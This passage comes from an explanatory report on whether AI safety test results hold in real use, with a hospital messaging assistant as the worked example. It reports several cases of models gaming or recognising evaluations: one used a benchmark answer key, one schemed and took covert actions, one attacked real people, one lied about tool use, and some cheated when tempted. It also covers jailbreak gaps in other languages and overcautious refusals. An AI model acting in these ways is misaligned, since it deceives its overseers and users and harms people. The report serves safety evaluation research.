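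Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules. Under Gemini's rules, a reply that offers at least one workable way forward can't score above 1 for omission harm, even if it withholds what the patient asked for. Two physicians who used the same rules agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. A hospital would have to decide whether "go to the emergency department" is enough help before it could count these failures.

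The two versions of each case differ not only in whether the user claims to be a doctor but also in tone, in the kind of request and in at least one clinical detail, so the study doesn't show that the claim itself changes the reply. Gringras also kept only cases that had made at least four models overcautious in pilot tests, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions. The patient may not have been better off with the schedule, since no guideline supports such a fast reduction.

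GPT-5.2 failed in the opposite direction, returning an empty reply to 73 of the 220 doctors' prompts and none of the 220 patients' prompts. Nearly all the empty replies had used up the output limit, so the cause may be technical. A developer who tested this setup only on patients' questions and then sold it to doctors would not have seen the problem in testing.

### When people use the models themselves

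Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well members of the public could get information from a model and act on it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and later used GPT-4o to simulate the patient.

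| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

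In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when given the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

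The second loss came when participants left the right condition out of their answers, which happened at least half the times the model mentioned it. This wasn't entirely their fault, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

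Exam scores didn't predict these problems. The models did well on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases where a model scored above 80%, the success rate among people using it was below 20%. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that such gaps come more from unstated assumptions than from bad benchmarks. One assumption behind an exam question is that someone has already picked out the relevant facts, and many participants failed at that step.

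These models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill. Newer models may ask better questions, and there is some encouraging evidence for products designed for a specific task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two structured assistants that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The study was offered to 5,960 US adults. Those who used the structured assistants felt prepared and knew what to ask more often than those who used the plain chatbot. But every group had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than a search engine, and people who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision.

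Expert users can also be misled by a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. The help made them more accurate overall but led some to accept wrong answers. Approval by a doctor or nurse is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks if the reviewer tends to trust the assistant.

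### Why simulated users are too easy

Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were much better than real people at naming a relevant condition. Their scores also poorly predicted which situations people would find hard. If people did 10 points worse in situations where simulated patients did 10 points worse, the slope relating the two would be 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, depending on the model, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

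In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found likely reasons in a different field, customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once and stay polite when something goes wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A real customer might start with "I need help with a return" and leave the agent to find out the rest. A prompt written to make one simulator more realistic improved some of its habits but made it less like people overall.

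Simulators also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries completed retail tasks with an agent. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 12 points for Standard American English and 20 for African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on simulation would have had less accurate results for the group the agent served worse.

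Some of this gap is an artefact of how the researchers sorted the tasks. They grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, then compared people's results with those same runs. If the agent failed a task all five times, bad luck may have been part of the reason, so people would tend to do better on that task even if the simulator were perfect. This can't easily explain the difference between dialects, because both groups got tasks from the same set.

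The choice of simulator also affects test results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could make a product look better just by choosing a different simulator.

### Safeguards in other languages

Government AI safety institutes have tested models together through an international network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. It found no later ones.

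*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the institutes' tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English and nine other languages, with prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Overall, results in other languages were within about 10–15% of the English ones. Jailbreak protection was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of replies were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, English did about 8% worse than the best other language for one model and 14% worse for the other.

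The language model used as a judge was too unreliable to measure differences of this size. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often a reply began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. This error makes the tested model look safer than it is. The human scores also have limits, because most languages had few annotators and the results come from a single run.

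The third exercise covered agents in nine languages and used two judges instead of one (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). But the human annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own scores and made the judges look more reliable than they were.

Translation can also change what a prompt tests. One prompt in the multilingual exercise concerned misuse of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotators judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired. The hospital developer could therefore translate the test conversations into Spanish, but only as a first check. Someone who knows the patients should also rewrite the prompts to match how those patients describe symptoms and which medicines they can buy.

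Newer studies show that the drop in refusals outside English depends heavily on the model and the language. In *LSR* (2026), refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to 35–55% in four West African languages. By contrast, in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly all harmful requests in every language configuration tested.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in languages with little training data, models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models often answered the harmful ones anyway. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that can recognise harmful requests in a language will also refuse them.

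A model can also become too cautious in another language. *HealMed* (2026) asked medical questions in nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused none of the 400 questions in English but eight of the 400 in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused almost none in any language.

### Choosing whom to test with

An evaluator can test user groups separately, recruit real users, simulate them, or limit who may use the product.

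| Choice | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stratify by user group | Which of the chosen groups get worse replies | Differences within a group, or what people do with the replies |
| Recruit real users | Whether people reach the right decision | The rate of rare failures, or results for people who didn't take part |
| Simulate users | Some failures in long conversations, at low cost | How often the product will fail with real people |
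| Restrict access | That the remaining users resemble those tested, if the restriction works | Whether the product is safe for the people it excludes |

Stratifying the tests, so that each group is tested separately, can require many more of them. By the rule of three, showing that a group's failure rate is below about 1% takes 300 independent tests without a failure. Five languages and three age bands make 15 groups, which would need 4,500 tests. The developer should start with the groups for whom an error would do the most damage, such as patients with kidney disease or those who take many medicines, and give the reviewers those patients' records. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found small but consistent disparities between demographic groups that choosing a different model did not fix, so a better model may not remove the differences.

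Claims about what patients will do need to be tested with real users. But 600 conversations, the number Bean and colleagues collected for each model, would contain only about five failures at the hospital's reweighted rate of 0.86%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 1.9%, too wide to tell whether the assistant meets a limit of 1.5%. User studies are better at finding large problems, such as patients leaving out their symptoms, than at estimating how often rare ones occur.

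Recruitment also leaves people out. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which, before seeing a specialist, real patients used a chatbot alone, used it with staff support, or didn't use it. Participants had to be between 20 and 80 and able to communicate by mobile phone, and people with psychological disorders were excluded. Even if the trial went well, a hospital that serves people the trial excluded would need other evidence about them.

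Simulated users are most useful for finding faults before real people take part. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare products across many tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. For the hospital, some simulated patients should leave out their allergies or ask about the wrong symptom. If the assistant never asks a follow-up question, the developer can fix that without knowing how often real patients make these mistakes.

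**Restricting access** makes sense when a group is small and the evidence about it is poor. If the tests covered only adults, the hospital can send messages about children to a nurse. The restriction has to depend on the patient's age rather than the account holder's, because parents will write on behalf of their children. People who are excluded may ask a general chatbot instead. According to a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. The hospital should therefore make sure that a nurse answers these messages soon enough that parents don't look elsewhere.

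## From the test environment to live use

A hospital can fix an assistant's tools and restrict its users during a test, but the assistant is still being tested rather than put to ordinary use. This difference hardly matters for a clinical prediction model. A sepsis model calculates a score from blood results and vital signs, and the same inputs give the same score whether a nurse or a researcher will read it. Staff may respond to its alerts in ways that change what happens to patients, but being studied doesn't change how the model calculates the score. Researchers can therefore learn from a silent run, in which the model scores real patients but staff don't see the results.

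The text of a test often looks different from what real users write. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed the benchmark from its oddly specific questions, then found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions is weak evidence of how well it would research a user's question, which would have no answer key to find.

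A model can behave differently in tests than in live use without understanding that it is being tested. It only has to respond to features that are common in tests and rare elsewhere, much as the hip-fracture model responded to the scanner.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *Evaluation Differential* (ED) as the difference in a measured behaviour between test-like contexts and contexts like ordinary use:

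ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the average score for the behaviour when the model gets a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D is the average when it gets the same tasks in contexts like ordinary use. A context includes the system prompt, the tools and the wording of the request. If the behaviour is a failure, a negative ED means that the model fails less often in test-like contexts than in ordinary ones. Each behaviour has its own ED. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests equally often in both contexts but cheat on coding tasks in only one. Reviewers have to score the behaviour the same way in both contexts.

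The paper also defines a normalised version, which divides ED by the typical standard deviation of the scores so that different behaviours can be compared. Normalising can make rare failures look unimportant. If a model fails 0.1% of the time under test and 1% of the time in use, the normalised difference is only about −0.12, smaller than what researchers conventionally call a small effect, even though failures are ten times as common in use. The paper recommends reporting the raw difference as well.

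An average score can't reveal ED, no matter how many tests it includes. The proof uses two hypothetical models that an evaluator tests half the time in test-like contexts and half in ordinary ones.

| | Safe replies under test | Safe replies in ordinary use | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Both models average 50%, so someone who sees only the average can't tell which one is unsafe in every ordinary conversation. Running more tests would make the average more precise but wouldn't distinguish the models, so the evaluator has to report the results for each context separately.

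Most safety tests are in a worse position than this because all their contexts are test-like. They estimate P_T but provide no data on P_D, so the tests and ordinary use do not overlap.

### Which claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by what a difference between test and use does to them.

| Type | Example for the hospital | What remains of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The assistant can send a message to the wrong patient", after it did so in a test | It still holds for the tested conditions, though it doesn't say how often this happens in use |
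| ED-degraded | "The assistant fails on 0.86% of messages" | The figure is weaker evidence; if the direction of the difference is known, it still gives a limit on one side |
| ED-inverted | "The assistant fails on at most 1.5% of messages", when other evidence puts the live rate above that | The developer has to withdraw the claim about live use |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | The claim is weakened until someone measures it |

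Some upper limits on failure rates also transfer to live use. If the testers deliberately provoke failures, and there is evidence that the model fails at least as often under test as in use, the failure rate in testing is a valid upper limit for live use.

The paper illustrates an inverted claim with a test for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its users don't share. The model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in use. Suppose other evidence suggests that ED is −20 percentage points. Rearranging the definition gives

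P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

which is well above the limit of 10%, although the test result was well below it. The claim would fail for any ED below 5% − 10%, or −5 points.

The figure of −20 points is an assumption for this example. A low rate in testing isn't itself a sign of a high rate in use, and the developer needs separate evidence to say that a claim has reversed.

The hospital's claim allows a much smaller difference. The reweighted failure rate is 0.86% and the limit is 1.5%, so the claim fails if the assistant's failure rate is more than 0.64 percentage points higher in live use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the developer would need about 4,500 requests in each kind of context.

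### How often models recognise a test

Anthropic has a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic used it and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models don't always say when they recognise a test. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly said in about 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test.

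In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared several signs that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognize tests. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also checked the model's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how it is being overseen.

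| Source of the transcripts | Separate copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench coding problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows what the model can work out when asked, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The other two show what it mentions unprompted, which is far less common. A developer who counted only explicit statements would have concluded that the model did not recognise most of the tests of cheating.

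Chow (June 2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people track what an AI system is doing are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The model may have considered the question without concluding that it was being evaluated, and even that conclusion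 would not show that it then behaved differently.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in a study of covert actions such as lying and sabotage. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, and the rate of these actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

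The training also made the models more aware of their situation, so the researchers tested how much of the improvement depended on that awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the measured improvement therefore came from the models recognising the tests. We can't say how common covert actions would be in live use, because a test without this reasoning differs from live use in many other ways.

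An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a difference in the opposite direction. It looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in live use, so the evaluations made the agents look less safe than they were.

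Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between evaluations and live use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. So a model may recognise a test and still do badly because it misunderstands what the testers want.

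Claude Fable 5.2, however, may cheat less when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put it in an environment that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not.

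Recognising that a situation is real doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. During a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was rerun in simulation, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

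Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model thought nothing was real. A hospital assistant that sends a test patient's records to the wrong address because it believes the patient is fictional could make the same mistake with a real patient.

Anthropic measures something closer to an effect on behaviour. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper also points out that a reader still can't tell whether the model would have behaved better or worse without this awareness, or by how much.

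Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If training was the cause, the improvement should also appear in live use.

### Making a test more like ordinary use

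Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that estimates ED directly. The auditor rewrites the contexts of the test tasks to resemble ordinary use, then runs the same version of the model on the original and rewritten tasks. People who don't know which contexts are which try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the features they rely on as possible cues. The auditor then removes the cues one at a time to see which change the result.

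For the hospital, an auditor might find that every invented patient gives their age in the first sentence and spells every medicine correctly. Rewriting the messages in the style of real ones would show whether these features affect the failure rate.

The model may still pick up on cues that people miss. Some tasks would never come up outside a test, and ED can't be estimated for them. The authors also want independent auditors or the organisations that use the product to have a say in what counts as ordinary use, because a developer deciding alone could choose contexts in which its model does well.

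Nobody had used the audit on a new evaluation when the paper appeared. The paper applies it only to published incidents, and in none of these had anyone measured the same behaviour both in testing and under matching conditions in ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can build tests from real conversations instead of trying to make artificial tests look realistic. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. The share of replies with a given problem is a forecast of how often that problem will occur after release. Once the model is released, the developer scores its real replies in the same way and compares the actual rate with the forecast.

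This nearly eliminated the difference. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

The researchers checked forecasts for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. For GPT-5.4, they covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. They had revised the forecasts after the model's release to make the replay more realistic, so they weren't strictly pre-release predictions. The table gives rates for six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

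| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools had tripled since the previous model, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted a large drop, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

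The researchers also compared the replay with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content such as hate or violence, across the three releases they studied. When the rate of a problem changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as the replay. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was on the behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, where it was closer for 8 of 11. That is still useful because a developer mainly needs warning of changes, but the developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

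Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use such forecasts in a safety claim. A developer could multiply each forecast by a safety factor, but a factor large enough to cover calculator hacking would make most of the other forecasts useless.

### Why some forecasts failed

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were then the same as in live use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and say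 they have since fixed it.

A test can give the wrong result even when the model cannot tell it from ordinary use. The model could not tell the replayed conversations from real ones, but the software around it was different.

Conversations are harder to replay when the model uses tools. A replayed coding agent may ask for a file that has changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions run by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it was at the time and records of earlier responses. When a model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and records,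 the figure was 11.6%.

For the hospital, the developer could replay old patient messages against a frozen copy of the records, using a messaging tool that doesn't deliver anything. OpenAI's published forecasts couldn't replace this test because they exclude conversations with file attachments and all traffic from business customers and from products that other companies build on its models. A hospital's assistant would be part of that business and product traffic.

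The method has other limits:

- It generates only the next reply, so it can miss problems that develop as the user and the model respond to each other. In early experiments, though, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.
- It can't find failures that are too rare to occur in the replayed conversations.
- Old conversations contain no requests for functions that didn't exist yet.

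Outside evaluators also generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider can thus get a rough estimate for a chat product, but the researchers haven't shown that this works for agents.

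### Releasing in stages

The only way to measure behaviour in live use is to observe it there. *Staged release* limits the possible harm by giving the product to a small group first and expanding only if results are good enough. The hospital could first have the assistant draft replies for nurses to send, then let it answer a tenth of messages directly, and then all of them.

Suppose the hospital receives 500 messages a day. In a month at the second stage, the assistant would answer about 1,500. If reviewers read every reply and find 13 failures, the rate is 0.87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.5%. The upper end would only just satisfy the hospital's limit of 1.5%. If no message went to the wrong patient, the rate of that failure could still be as high as 0.2%, or one a day at full volume.

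The first stage is also a source setting, and it can differ from the full release just as a test can. Patients who volunteer for it may be younger and more comfortable with technology than other patients. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the patients at random.

The system prompt should also stay the same at every stage. Telling the assistant that a nurse will check each reply might affect its behaviour, so deleting that sentence after the drafting stage would make the early results weaker evidence about the later stages.

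A stage also has to last long enough. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release. But Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Good results over two weeks are therefore limited evidence about the following year, even if the model's weights never change.

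### Systems that learn during use

All these methods assume that the deployed model has the same weights as the tested one. This is usually true of current language models. The developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. Conversations with users don't change the weights, which stay the same until the developer trains a new version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen with *continual learning*, where a model updates its weights while it serves users. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from which suggestions people accept. If users sometimes push back when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons, the assistant may gradually learn to refuse less often, although nobody attacked it or intended the change.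 After six months, the original tests of its refusals would no longer describe the model in use.

In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the model itself, M, is now changing. The effects of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so new learning can overwrite them.

A model can remember earlier conversations without learning in this sense. If it stores notes and reads them later, its weights stay the same and the notes are part of the scaffold. The notes can still change its behaviour, but the developer can delete them and return to the tested configuration. By contrast, nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. The developer could restore a saved copy of the tested weights, but would lose everything the model had learned since.

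A model that keeps updating its weights is difficult to retest fast enough. Showing that two versions of the hospital assistant have failure rates within 0.2 points of each other took about 11,500 requests per version. The hospital receives that many messages in 23 days, and an assistant that updated its weights every night would change 23 times in that period. If the model also learns from the test conversations, it may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer.

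The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state and re-evaluating the model if it exceeds that limit. It also suggests logging what the model learns and keeping the parts that control safety separate from the parts that learn. It says none of these ideas is fully developed. A drift limit needs a measure of distance that predicts changes in behaviour, since a small change in the weights could matter a great deal if it affects refusals.

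According to the same article, the most advanced models did not yet use continual learning at scale as of January 2026. A hospital offered an assistant that learns continually can ask the developer to collect what the assistant would have learned and release it as a new fixed version every few months. The assistant would adapt more slowly, but the hospital could test each version before patients used it.

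## Justifying the claim and writing down its limits

Whether the hospital gets a fixed assistant or a new version every few months, the developer has to explain why test results justify a claim about real patients. A *safety case* sets out that reasoning as a structured argument that reviewers can check. Nuclear power, aviation and several other industries have used safety cases for decades, and some AI companies have started to adopt them.

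In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts. They illustrate these with a sketch for a general chatbot, but don't claim the sketch would be good enough for a real chatbot.

| Part | What it states | General chatbot | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | Anyone with a free account can use it | Staff check every draft; adult patients only |
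| Objective | What "safe enough" means | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more | A harmful error in fewer than 10% of drafts |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | The model isn't capable enough to cause such an event | Each type of request fails about as often at the hospital as in the test |
| Evidence | Test results and other findings | Capability tests, expert consultation, reports from outside testers | 10,000 test requests and the hospital's message log |

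The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. Showing that the team followed good practice isn't enough, because the claim is about outcomes.

The 29 failures in 10,000 test requests occurred in the source setting, but the claim is about the hospital. To apply the result there, the developer has to argue that the message log gives the right mix of requests, that the assistant has the same prompt and tools as in the test, and that it behaves the same way in live use. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

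This step is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. A reader of such a case can't tell why a laboratory test is evidence about attacks elsewhere.

The chatbot's objective is a rate of 1 in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, demonstrating that directly would take 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the developer has to argue for it indirectly, in this case from what the model can't do.

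### Unable to cause harm, or prevented from causing it

An *inability argument*, as Buhl and colleagues call it, is that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. A safeguard argument is that the system could cause harm but something reliably prevents it, such as a filter, a software restriction or a human reviewer. A change of setting can undermine either argument, in different ways.

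| Change | Inability argument | Safeguard argument |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The tool may supply the missing ability, as when an assistant that could only write replies can now send them | The tool may open a route that the safeguard doesn't cover, as when a filter reads replies but not what the assistant writes into a record |
| New users | Experts may get more out of the model than the testers did | More determined users may find a way around the safeguard, or write in a language it handles badly |
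| New environment | Abilities that were too weak to do harm in the test may be enough where defences are poorer | The safeguard may be missing or overloaded, as when no nurse is on duty at night |

An inability argument is only as strong as the testers' *elicitation*, meaning their efforts to get the best performance out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest giving testers more access than users will have. For example, testers might be allowed to further train a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. If the testers can't make the model do something dangerous with these advantages, ordinary users probably can't either. Here, unusually, a difference between source and target makes the inference safer. This reasoning stops working if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users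 then have the same advantages.

One successful demonstration refutes an inability argument, but a safeguard argument can still hold after a few failures if the objective allows them. The hospital's assistant can't message the wrong patient if it has no messaging tool, so the developer can make an inability argument. Once the assistant has the tool, the developer needs a safeguard argument, which relies on the software block that allows messages only to the patient whose record is open. Testers then have to try to defeat the block, for example by opening a second patient's record while the assistant is still writing to the first.

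### Parts made for an unknown car

Carmakers have a similar problem because many of their suppliers don't know which car a part will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop such a part as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier makes assumptions about what the part will have to do and what the rest of the car will do around it, then develops and tests the part against them. The supplier provides these assumptions with the part, usually in a safety manual. The company that installs the part has to confirm that each assumption is true of its car. If one isn't, the company analyses the effect and shows that the difference doesn't matter for safety, changes the car's design, or gets the part changed.

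Suppose a chip controls electric power steering. The chipmaker might assume that when the chip reports an internal fault, another part of the car switches off the steering motor within 10 milliseconds. The driver's safety depends on both the report and the shutoff. The chipmaker can show that the chip reports its faults, but only the carmaker can show that the motor switches off in time.

Ariane 5's guidance unit was effectively a part of this kind, but nobody checked its assumption about horizontal velocity against the new rocket's trajectory.

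To apply the idea to AI, suppose the company that built the hospital assistant licensed the model from a larger developer. The developer would publish the conditions under which its safety results hold, and the company and the hospital would confirm the conditions they control.

| Assumed condition | Who can confirm it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The product runs the version of the model that was tested | Model developer | Announce every change and keep the tested version available |
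| The developer didn't train the model on cases resembling the safety tests | Model developer | Let an outside reviewer search the training data |
| Allergies and safety instructions reach every model call that needs them | Company that built the assistant | Log the inputs |
| The patient is an adult | Hospital | Check the date of birth in the record |
| A nurse has time to read each reply before sending it | Hospital | Compare the number of drafts with the number of staff on each shift |

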